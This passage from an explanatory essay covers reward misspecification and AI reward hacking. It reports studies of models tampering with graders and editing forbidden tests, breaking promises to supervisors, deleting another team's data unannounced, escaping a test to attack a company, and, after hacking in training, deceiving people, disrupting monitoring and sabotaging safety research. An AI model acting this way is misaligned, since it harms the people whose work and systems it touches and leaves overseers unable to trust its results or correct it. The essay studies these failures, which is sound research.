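| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimisation helps at first because the service had neglected revenue and engagement. After the midpoint, each further gain in them does more harm than good. A designer who checked the service only in the first half would conclude that the objective worked.

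Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the objective ends at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the system could trade a little more of it for an attribute in the objective. Their main theorem gives two conditions under which the loss of true value has no limit. The first is that, for any level of true value, the possible states at or above that level form a closed and bounded set, which roughly means that endless gains in one attribute can't make up for endless losses in another. The second is that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. When both hold, optimising any incomplete objective eventually pushes true value below any given level. In the example, the loss stays small because the omitted attribute can't fall below zero.

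As a remedy, they suggest that people revise the objective at regular intervals in response to the current state of the world. The system can then produce value even under pessimistic assumptions about how it behaves between revisions. The hospital's backers did this when they subtracted points for restraint and then for sedation, but revision works only if someone notices what is becoming scarce.

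### Proxies that cannot mislead

Some incomplete objectives are harmless. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if a change in behaviour that raises the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" describes a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable. The robot may ignore the kitchen, but a plan that scores higher than another on the proxy is never worse for the owner.

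This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose plan X is to clean the attic half the time and do nothing else. Plan Y is to clean the attic 40% of the time and always clean the kitchen. The proxy scores X at 0.5 and Y at 0.4, while the true reward scores X at 0.5 and Y at 1.4.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If a system can choose any random mixture of actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all behaviour exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives everything the same score. Ruling out behaviour with low proxy reward or very random behaviour doesn't change this. But if the system must choose from a finite list, and the list contains policies that behave differently, there is always an unhackable proxy that ranks them differently from the true reward without giving them all the same score. A hospital that let its AI choose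 only among 50 approved care plans could therefore have such a proxy in principle, but to check a candidate it would need to know how the true reward ranks the plans.

The definition is strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A hackable proxy might never cause trouble in practice. For example, a proxy for washing dishes counts as hackable if the robot could neglect the dishes and solve climate change, although no robot is likely to discover how to do that while learning to wash dishes.

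### Overoptimisation curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this rise and fall in language models. Human ratings were too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models to predict which answer in each pair it scored higher, then optimised answers to score well on the smaller models. As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then fell.

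They tried reinforcement learning and a simpler method called best-of-n, in which a model writes n answers and a reward model picks one. They measured how far each method had moved the system from its original behaviour by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions. For best-of-n, it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is its square root, the gold score follows

R = d(α − βd)

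Here α is the initial rate of improvement and β is the rate at which overoptimisation sets in. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1.0 when the reward model picks from about 150 answers, and falls to 0.66 when it picks from 60,000. The researchers chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the formula is d(α − β log d).

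Larger reward models and more data both gave higher peaks, although fewer than about 2,000 comparisons made little difference. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal effect. For instance, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, then keep rewarding length when answers are already too long. A penalty for moving away from the original behaviour worked no better than stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

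The gold score was a stand-in for what people want, so these experiments don't measure any gap between the two. Gao and colleagues also warned that the curves may not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate the measure.

Later work has extended the curves. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and found that the peak gold reward grew in line with the square root of log M, though a formula with log M fitted almost as well. By the square-root formula, half of the improvement over this range comes from increasing M to about 10,000. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) tested language models as judges in 16 configurations. Gold ratings rose with the size of both the judge and the model being trained, but the paper does not claim a universal law, partly because the evaluator that gave the gold ratings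 also selected which versions of the trained models to count.

People can also retrain the reward model on fresh feedback as the system changes. Gao and colleagues calculate that, if the curve keeps its shape, k rounds of retraining improve the result by an amount proportional to log k, so going from four rounds to eight helps only as much as going from one to two. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that overoptimisation persists across the main training methods and when systems choose among finished answers.

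### A lower bound on what the designer must specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues ask how much a designer would have to tell a very capable AI for a fixed outcome-based objective to be safe. They define catastrophe by comparison with two kinds of ignorance.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two hypothetical AIs. The first knows nothing about the world or about what people want, like a robot controlled by an untrained neural network, which falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. The best expected true reward such an AI can achieve is the "contemporary value", which roughly represents how things stand before anyone deploys a capable AI. The second knows the world perfectly but pursues an objective unrelated to what people want, and might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. The best expected true reward it can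 achieve is the "primordial value", which the researchers assume is close to zero. A catastrophe is an expected true reward below a chosen threshold between these two values, so the threshold determines how much worse than leaving things alone a result must be to count.

One example is a coding system that maintains the software for an energy grid. It is scored on the number of power cuts and on whether its code passes simulated tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, so the system loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that the code still passes. A designer who foresaw this could forbid it, but there are too many such possibilities to list in advance.

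The theorem concerns the mutual information between the true reward r\* and the proxy r̂, which is the number of bits the proxy carries about what the designer wants. For an AI that maximises the proxy to stay above the threshold V, this must satisfy

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ D / p

D = V log₂(V/b) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − b))

The baseline b is the primordial value plus half a standard deviation. The attainability p is the chance, averaged over possible environments, that a fully informed AI could bring about the outcome for which this average is highest.

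D reflects the information needed to pick out a safe outcome. Dividing by p accounts for the possibility that this outcome is unattainable. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the designer must list about a million safe outcomes to expect one that the AI can reach.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the baseline is 0.01 and attainability is one in a million. D is then 0.5 × log₂(50) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99), or about 2.33 bits. Dividing by one in a million gives the theorem's minimum of about 2.3 million bits, which is under 300 kilobytes and usually less than a photograph on a phone. That minimum is easy to meet, but meeting it might not be enough for safety.

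Marklund and colleagues get prohibitive numbers by making more extreme assumptions. Since an outcome in the coding example is a long record of observations, they suggest that specifying one might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of them. Low attainability alone doesn't produce such numbers, since even at one in a billion the example above needs only about 290 megabytes. For D itself to reach a terabyte with a threshold of 0.5, the baseline would have to be about 1 divided by 2 to the power of 16 trillion, which is hard to imagine even if almost every outcome is worthless.

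### Whether the bound survives generalisation

The theorem also assumes that each outcome's true reward is independent of the others, so learning that people like one outcome tells us nothing about any other. This assumption is clearly false. If a patient recovers and goes home, her family will be equally glad whether she leaves at 2:00 or 2:01.

Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups. Every outcome in a group has the same true reward, but the groups are still independent of each other. The formula stays the same, except that p becomes the chance that the AI can attain at least one outcome in a group.

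They argue that this may not help much. If the outcomes in a group are all attainable in exactly the same environments, the group is no easier to reach than any one of its members. But if they are attainable in different environments, the group can be much easier to reach. Suppose a group contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The chance that at least one is attainable is about 63%, and the minimum falls from 2.3 million bits to fewer than four.

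Real cases probably lie between these extremes. Two ways of helping the same patient recover may depend on the same scarce drug, or one may still be available when the other is not. The theorem clearly shows how a fixed objective could fail, but it doesn't establish that specifying a safe one is impractical. Whether it is impractical depends on how people's judgements generalise, which Marklund and colleagues leave to future work to examine more fully.

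### How limited optimisation can still help

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. They penalise the AI for moving away from a harmless starting policy, rather than letting it simply maximise the proxy. The AI then chooses each plan with probability proportional to the plan's starting probability multiplied by e^(λ × proxy score), where λ sets the optimisation pressure.

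Suppose half of the hospital's possible plans are ordinary, with a proxy score of 0 and a true reward of 0.5. Nearly all the rest are good, with a proxy score of 1 and a true reward of 0.8. One plan in a million is disastrous, with a proxy score of 10 and a true reward of −1.

| Pressure λ | Chance of the disastrous plan | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.65 |
| 1 | 1.2% | 0.70 |
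| 2 | 99% | −0.98 |

Moderate pressure improves the average, though a hospital would hardly accept a 1.2% chance of disaster. Twice the pressure makes disaster almost certain.

According to the theorem, some proxy and some positive amount of optimisation pressure will give a better result than the contemporary value, however little information the designer supplies. The only condition is that some of the best uninformed policies may turn out better than others. Designers can't learn from the proof which proxy to use or when to stop optimising. Gao and colleagues could see the peak in their curves because they had gold scores, which a hospital doesn't have for good care.

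Developers already limit optimisation by keeping a language model close to its original version or by ending training early. Both methods also limit what the system can achieve, so Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the objective as the AI works, using corrections from people and their answers when the AI asks about outcomes it is unsure of. Their theorems don't apply to such a system, because they assume that the designer fixes the objective before the AI learns about its environment. The theorems also don't show how a system behaves once training has ended and its parameters no longer change.

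### Objectives that are almost right

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an AI objective is guaranteed to be safe if it matches people's values nearly everywhere. The paper calls an objective catastrophic if the expected value to people falls to the lowest possible level as the AI's optimising power grows without limit.

In the first model, the world has a finite number of states, and training ensures that the AI's values differ from people's in at most a given share of those states. In the example, an AI controls two railway switches at a junction. People want both trains to go straight, and the trains crash if both turn.

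| Switches | Value to people | Value to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The AI is right about three states out of four, but a powerful AI will cause the crash. Unless people regard some state as perfect, a single wrong state is always enough to allow a catastrophic objective. With 20 switches there are about a million states, and training would have to get every one of them right.

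The second model has a continuous range of states, and training ensures that the AI's values are within a chosen tolerance of people's, except in a small share of cases. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic objective can meet this condition, however strict it is. The objective can match people's values almost everywhere but have a very narrow spike at the state people like least.

The third model shows that listing everything people care about, the natural reply to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, may not be enough. Even an AI that values every attribute may trade them off differently than people do. A restaurant's AI that values both the number of meals and the satisfaction of customers could serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction entirely. The AI will at least avoid waste, since it ends where nobody can improve one attribute without reducing another. But if people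 would hate even one of these efficient results, some objective that includes every attribute leads to it.

These theorems show that bad objectives can pass the tests, but not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues say that their spiked objective is not particularly natural, and they expect the most natural objectives that pass a strong test to be well aligned. Estimating the danger would require knowing how likely training is to produce each possible objective. Meanwhile, Cross and colleagues recommend designs that limit optimisation, such as quantilizers, which choose at random from the better options.

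### Testing on requirements the system has not seen

*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) proposes a way to test whether a system has learned more than its stated objective. Its framework, Aligned-PAC, extends "probably approximately correct" learning, a standard theory of when success on a sample of examples carries over to new ones. It applies the same idea to requirements, so designers train a system on some requirements and test it on others it has never encountered.

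Each requirement has a measure of failure, a set of situations and an acceptable limit. The hospital might require that, among patients who have validly refused treatment, staff continue treating at most 1%. Once the system meets a requirement, it gets no credit for doing better. This prevents a common problem in training self-driving cars to imitate people, where a system can raise its average score by predicting ordinary driving slightly better even if it becomes worse at avoiding rare hazards. With a separate requirement for hazards, better ordinary driving can't compensate for collisions.

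To validate a finished system, testers draw new requirements at random and compare the system's violations on these with its violations on the training requirements. For an error of at most ε with confidence 1 − δ, the simple version of the test uses N = 8 ln(4/δ)/ε² new requirements and 1/ε examples of each, rounded up. With an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, that means 3,506 new requirements with ten examples each. The testers also make 3,506 draws from the training requirements, with ten fresh examples each, for 70,120 examples in total.

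The error tolerance is looser than it sounds because it applies to the average squared violation. If the system exceeded the limit by 0.3 on every new requirement, so that staff continued treatment after 31% of valid refusals instead of 1%, the average would be only 0.09, and the test could miss the violations completely. Reducing the error to 0.01 would take about 350,000 new requirements and 70 million examples. A more efficient method needs about 100 times as many examples, rather than 1,000 times, to make the error ten times smaller. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that no method can improve on this more efficient rate in general.

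They also offer a smaller pass-or-fail test with 60 requirements and 35 examples for each, or 2,100 examples. If a system exceeds the limit by more than 0.1 on over 10% of all requirements, it has at most a 5% chance of passing all 60. However, a system that only just meets its limits may fail by chance.

Neither test is good at finding very rare failures. A system that fails one requirement in 1,000 has a 94% chance of passing all 60. A narrow spike of the kind Cross and colleagues describe could therefore go unnoticed unless the testers deliberately included many requirements about extreme situations. The testers must also finalise the system before they draw the new requirements, and draw more if they change the system in response to the results.

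Nobody yet knows how many training requirements a system needs before it reliably meets new ones. The guarantees also apply only to the pool of requirements that the testers draw from. The hospital's backers could each contribute requirements without agreeing on the reasons for them, and patients could add their own. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI could propose more, but it might overlook the same things as the system it tests. If nobody thinks of heavy sedation, neither the training nor the test will include it.

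## Evidence of gaming in language models

In 2016, an OpenAI agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners circled for points instead of finishing the race. It had no general knowledge of races, so it had no way to infer that its designers wanted it to finish.

Modern language models can usually identify what people want from them, but some cheat anyway. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, tested OpenAI's o3 on software and AI research tasks. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3 sometimes tampered with the code that scored its work, or looked for a correct answer that the scoring program had already calculated.

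METR caught an early version of o3 cheating in 0.7% of runs on one collection of tasks, HCAST, and in at least 30% of runs on another, RE-Bench. On one RE-Bench task, o3 cheated every time. The RE-Bench tasks let the model read the whole scoring function, which may have prompted the cheating. They may also have been harder, and METR used different software to run them, so the comparison doesn't show which difference explains the higher rate.

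After o3 planned one of these exploits, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its exploits were what the user wanted.

METR also added instructions to a task on which o3 usually cheated, and ran each version 20 times. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces the results:

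| Added instruction | Runs in which o3 planned to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will help Alzheimer's research | 70% |

No instruction changed the result by more than three runs out of 20, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

People who attempted METR's tasks could earn money for high scores, yet METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way, though they had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late. METR's counts for models are probably too low. When it compared its two methods of finding cheats on an older model, the methods found five cases in total, but only two were found by both.

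### Tests that contradict the instructions

Deciding what counts as cheating often takes judgement. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoided this problem by giving models programming tasks whose tests no correct program could pass. For example, the description might ask for a program that recognises prime numbers, while one test requires it to reject 7. The instructions were to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so a model could pass only by cheating.

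GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks that involved repairing realistic software projects when one test had the wrong expected result, and 54% when the tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong expected result, it passed only 2.9%. Some models edited the tests, although this was forbidden. Others wrote programs that recognised the tests and returned the required answers.

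The wording of the instructions made a big difference on the short problems. With contradictory tests and loose instructions, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time. When the instructions told it to stop and explain any flawed test, the rate fell to 1%. For o3, the rate fell from more than 85% to 33%. On the larger projects, strict wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

Letting models stop and ask for human help worked better on the larger projects. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. The option did little harm to the models' performance on ordinary tasks. METR's instructions may have failed because they prohibited cheating without offering another way to finish, but this is only a guess because the two studies used different tasks. A hospital could let its AI refer a case to staff when the AI can't meet its target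 honestly, and not count the referral as a failure.

Zhong and colleagues also tried hiding the tests. This brought cheating close to zero, but the models did worse on ordinary tasks. Letting the models read the tests but not change them restored their performance on those tasks, though the models could still write programs that recognised the tests. Other language models that checked the records for cheating caught 86% to 89% of it on the short problems but 42% to 65% on the larger projects.

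All these tasks were impossible, so the rates show how often models cheat when they cannot succeed honestly and do not estimate cheating in ordinary use.

### Training for sales, votes and engagement

METR and Zhong and colleagues tested finished models, whereas El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, from the Qwen and Llama families, to compete for an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, or social media posts about news articles. Another language model played 20 audience members with different personalities, who compared two messages and chose one. Training made the models more likely to write the kind of message that won, although their instructions were still to be truthful.

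The table shows results for a training method in which the models also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message. The gain is a trained model's win rate against its untrained version, minus 50 percentage points. GPT-4o judged whether each message was deceptive, meaning that it misrepresented a product or contained disinformation.

| Task and model | Gain from training | Deceptive before | Deceptive after |
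|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, but most of the increases were small in absolute terms. Even after the largest relative increase, which El and Zou report as 188.6%, more than 95% of posts contained no disinformation. In the sixth case, Llama's social media posts became more popular and less deceptive, so competing for attention did not always increase deception.

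The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3% increase raised deceptive marketing by 5.7%.

Simulated customers may not behave like real ones, but when El and Zou showed people pairs of sales pitches, participants preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56%). The simulated customers saw only the pitches, not the product descriptions behind them, so a false claim could win a sale without any penalty. An objective that also penalized returns might have discouraged some of those claims.

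### Cheating that spreads

El and Zou looked for deception in the tasks they had trained the models on. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of whether cheating in training leads to other kinds of misbehaviour. According to Rogero, models that learned to reward hack became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training with human feedback removed the misbehaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. A developer who tested such a model only in conversation could have thought it was safe.

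The Anthropic researchers reduced the wider misbehaviour by telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable. The model could still earn rewards through the same exploits, but it was now following instructions when it used them. One explanation is that it learned to exploit a faulty test without learning to disregard what people want.

Rogero cautions that nobody understands well why this reframing works. Jan Dubiński and colleagues reported in 2026 that common remedies can hide misbehaviour until a particular context triggers it. The Anthropic researchers recommend the reframing as one safeguard among several.

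Cheating can also spread between AI agents without further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the instructions said that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Some may have read those instructions as permission to cheat.

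Among agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had succeeded, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. Agents who had earlier seen a successful cheat also cheated 70% of the time on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents who had seen only an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

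### Siding with the grader

*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward hacking, in which a model games its objective, from reward-seeking, in which it thinks about its reward. A model can do either without the other. The boat was reward hacking but had no concept of a reward. A model that considers cheating on a test but decides against it because the grader would probably notice is reward-seeking, even though it behaves as its designers intended.

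A reward-seeking model can behave well, so researchers need a way to find out why a model behaves well. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what models believed about their graders, the automated processes that score their work. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy learned that the grader rewarded one behavior and the company's leaders wanted the opposite, while the other copy learned the reverse.

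A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives the measure as a formula. If f is some behaviour, then

grader gap = (rate of f when the grader wants f) − (rate of f when the grader wants the opposite)

In both cases, the other party wants the opposite of what the grader wants. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of zero, and one that always obeyed the grader would have a gap of 100 percentage points.

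Researchers tested saved versions of o3 from a single run of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to complete its task. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 24% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, widening the gap from 16 percentage points to 78.

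The late version also broke its promise nearly 87% of the time before it had read any of the documents. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty made it much more honest, but only because it expected to be rewarded for it. On coding style, where the choices had no moral importance, the gap in favour of the grader also tended to grow during training, though the strength of this trend varied between tests.

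Højmark and colleagues also examined models that other researchers had trained to reward hack. This training raised the average gap from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The gap changed far less for a version of Kimi K2.5, another open model.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the main result with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its training on verifiable rewards. It did not find the increase in reward seeking. This was one person's course project, and Olmo may be less able than o3 to reason about its grader, but the result suggests that training on verifiable rewards need not make a model seek reward.

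The variety of training tasks may partly explain gaming. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

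Suppose a model trains on 100 kinds of task, each with a different exploitable flaw. A trick that exploits one flaw can earn reward on only one kind of task, but the habit of working out what the grader checks can earn reward on all 100, so training has many more chances to reinforce that habit.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a simplified mathematical model. In the model, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominate even if the system hardly ever thinks about reward at first. Each tenfold cut in the starting probability requires multiplying the variety by roughly the same factor. If this holds for real systems, developers face an awkward choice, because varied training also makes a model useful for many kinds of work.

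### What the differences between models show

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished the task without telling anyone.

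Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports cheating rates from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The four models with downloadable weights cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs, and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. The estimates are imprecise (Claude Opus 5.5's is 4.1%, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8%), but this uncertainty is far too small to explain the difference between the lowest and highest rates.

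Cheating rates differ more between developers than they should if rewarding outcomes were enough to determine them, since all the leading developers are expanding their use of reinforcement learning. The rates also vary within companies. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs, well below Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1%, more than three times the rate of Claude Opus 5.5.

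Gray Swan's figures don't show which training choices made the difference, because the models also differ in ability and many other ways. Greater ability doesn't explain the difference either, because the evidence on its effect is mixed. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, except among Claude models, but Rogero cites another benchmark on which more capable models cheated less.

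Experiments that change one thing at a time are more informative. The o3 versions came from a single training run, and the later ones sided with the grader more, so rewards can make a model more prone to gaming. In its reframing experiment, Anthropic kept the rewards the same and changed only what it told the model about cheating, and the wider misbehaviour fell. These results suggest that outcome objectives create an incentive to game them, but that developers' other choices strongly affect how a model responds.

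Objectives that aren't based on outcomes create the same incentive. OpenAI once gave ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality using a reward model that scored the style of its text, not the results. The reward model happened to give higher scores to text that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so several versions of ChatGPT began mentioning them constantly. A medical system trained without reinforcement learning made a related mistake when it learned to detect pneumonia partly by recognising which hospital had taken the X-ray. A developer who replaced outcomes with ratings of the AI's text would still face the risk of gaming.

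A low rate on Gray Swan's test might also make a model look more honest than it is, because a reward-seeking model that recognises a test of honesty has a reason to be honest. Højmark and colleagues saw GPT-5.5 treat a conflict between a user and a grader as a test, and give the user's preferred answer for that reason.

The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models took prohibited shortcuts in cybersecurity tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. When testers asked about this behaviour afterwards, the models called it wrong less than half the time. The institute treats the cheating rates it measured as minimums because its automatic monitor may have missed some cases.

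### Acemoglu's case for simpler metrics and narrower models

The economist Daron Acemoglu (2026) argues in *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* that developers are creating "distorted intelligence". Reinforcement learning, he says, relentlessly optimises for imperfect measures such as user approval, engagement and completed tasks. Developers also retrain an entire general-purpose model for each new skill, such as coding or legal work. He suspects that each round can distort the model's behaviour elsewhere, though he accepts that nobody can be sure. He recommends simpler measures that are harder to game, and models that work only in clearly defined fields.

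Acemoglu's main example is an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on the test. One agent acknowledged in its reasoning that the attack was outside the task's scope, but continued because the task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. This fits what Zhong and colleagues found about impossible tasks and what Vaid found about the influence of teammates. It also suggests remedies that Acemoglu doesn't emphasise, such as giving agents a way to report that a task is impossible.

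The studies support him more on measures that are hard to game than on simple ones. AI systems gamed simple measures such as a boat's score, a passed test and a sale. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They began with two simple rewards, one that scored how concerning the findings were and one that recorded only success or failure. The auditor gamed both by manufacturing alarming findings or stating conclusions it had not established.

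Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model, and added models with nothing hidden to find so that the auditor would lose points for false alarms. This more complicated reward was harder to game. After training, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 matched the larger Claude Opus 4.6 at auditing.

The evidence on narrower models is mixed. Anthropic's study supports Acemoglu's concern that a bad habit learned in one kind of training can spread to other tasks, and a model that works in only one field has fewer tasks for it to spread to. The hypothesis about varied training also favours narrow models, since a model trained on one kind of task gains less from a general habit of studying its grader. But GPT-6.2 Astra, a general-purpose model, had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests, so broad training doesn't have to produce frequent cheating.

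Narrow models can still game their objectives. The boat's AI could only race, and El and Zou trained separate models for sales, elections and social media. Limiting the hospital's AI to surgical planning would stop it from applying bad habits to other work, but it could still lower its death rate by turning away the sickest patients.

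## What a stated outcome leaves unsaid

An AI can lower the hospital's death rate by turning away the sickest patients, without falsifying a record or breaking a rule. The backers asked for fewer deaths after surgery, and the register counts those deaths correctly. They didn't add that the hospital should still treat the people who most need it, because it hadn't occurred to them that anyone would turn those people away.

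### A wish for a rescue

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. If its owner asks for heads and flips a coin, the coin comes up heads. The device has no mind, so it cannot misunderstand its owner or wish them harm.

In the story, the owner uses a wheelchair and their elderly mother is inside a burning building. The pump doesn't accept English, so the owner shows it a photograph of her and asks for her to be as far as possible from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. The pump also has a regret button and avoids futures in which the owner presses it, but a burning beam kills the owner before they can.

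If the owner had ruled out explosions, the mother might instead fall from a second-storey window and break her neck. If the owner also required her to survive, she might come out with terrible burns or never recover from the fright. The owner would let the family dog die to save her but would not let another person die, and might be unsure if that person were a murderer.

Whether each side effect is acceptable depends on the owner's other values, and nobody can tell in advance which of those values a particular rescue will involve. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". He thinks a complete description of someone's morality would be finite but very long. Firefighters don't need such a description because they would never consider blowing up the building.

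### Paying for the measurable part of a job

Economists study a milder form of this problem in employment. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but critics expected them to neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests didn't cover, so they preferred a fixed salary.

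The critics can be right even if the tests measure basic skills perfectly. Suppose a teacher divides their effort between a task that the school can measure exactly and one that it can't measure at all. As long as the teacher does some of both, the best rate of pay for the measured task is

α = B₁ − B₂ × k

Here B₁ is the value of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the value of a little more effort on the unmeasured one. The number k is how much effort the unmeasured task loses for each unit the measured task gains.

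Suppose an hour of test practice is worth 10 and an hour of creative work is worth 15. If each extra hour of practice displaces half an hour of creative work, the school should pay a bonus of 10 − 7.5 = 2.5 per hour of practice. If it displaces a full hour, the result is 10 − 15 = −5, so the school should pay no bonus and might discourage practice. But if practice increases creative work by making it easier to teach, the bonus should be more than 10.

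Holmstrom and Milgrom use a similar argument to explain why contracts for home renovation rarely reward prompt completion, even though delays are common and easy to measure. Suppose a builder will happily work eight hours a day for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how they divide the time. The homeowner can ask for four hours of careful work and four hours on keeping to the schedule. With even a small bonus for speed, the builder does best by spending every hour on speed. In the model, a fast job done without any care is worthless, so the best contract has no bonus.

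Another of their remedies is to give the measurable tasks to one worker and the rest to another. The hospital could let its AI schedule the operating theatres, where delays are easy to count, and have nurses on a fixed salary comfort confused patients. This works less well if the tasks affect each other, for example if a tighter schedule leaves the nurses less time for each patient.

A fixed salary works because many people do some good work without a bonus. An AI that learned all its behaviour from rewards would not have this habit, although a language model that first learned from human writing might. An AI also doesn't tire of pursuing its objective, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem describes how far it can then reduce whatever that objective omits.

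### Report cards for heart surgeons

In December 1990, New York State began publishing hospitals' death rates for heart bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania began publishing similar figures that November. Several studies of New York's bypass patients found that care improved greatly.

*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) points out that such studies leave out patients who never get an operation. Surgeons can decline to operate on someone but can't choose who has a heart attack, so the researchers followed all elderly heart attack patients in Medicare, the public insurance programme, as well as those who had a bypass. They compared changes in the two states with changes elsewhere between 1987 and 1994.

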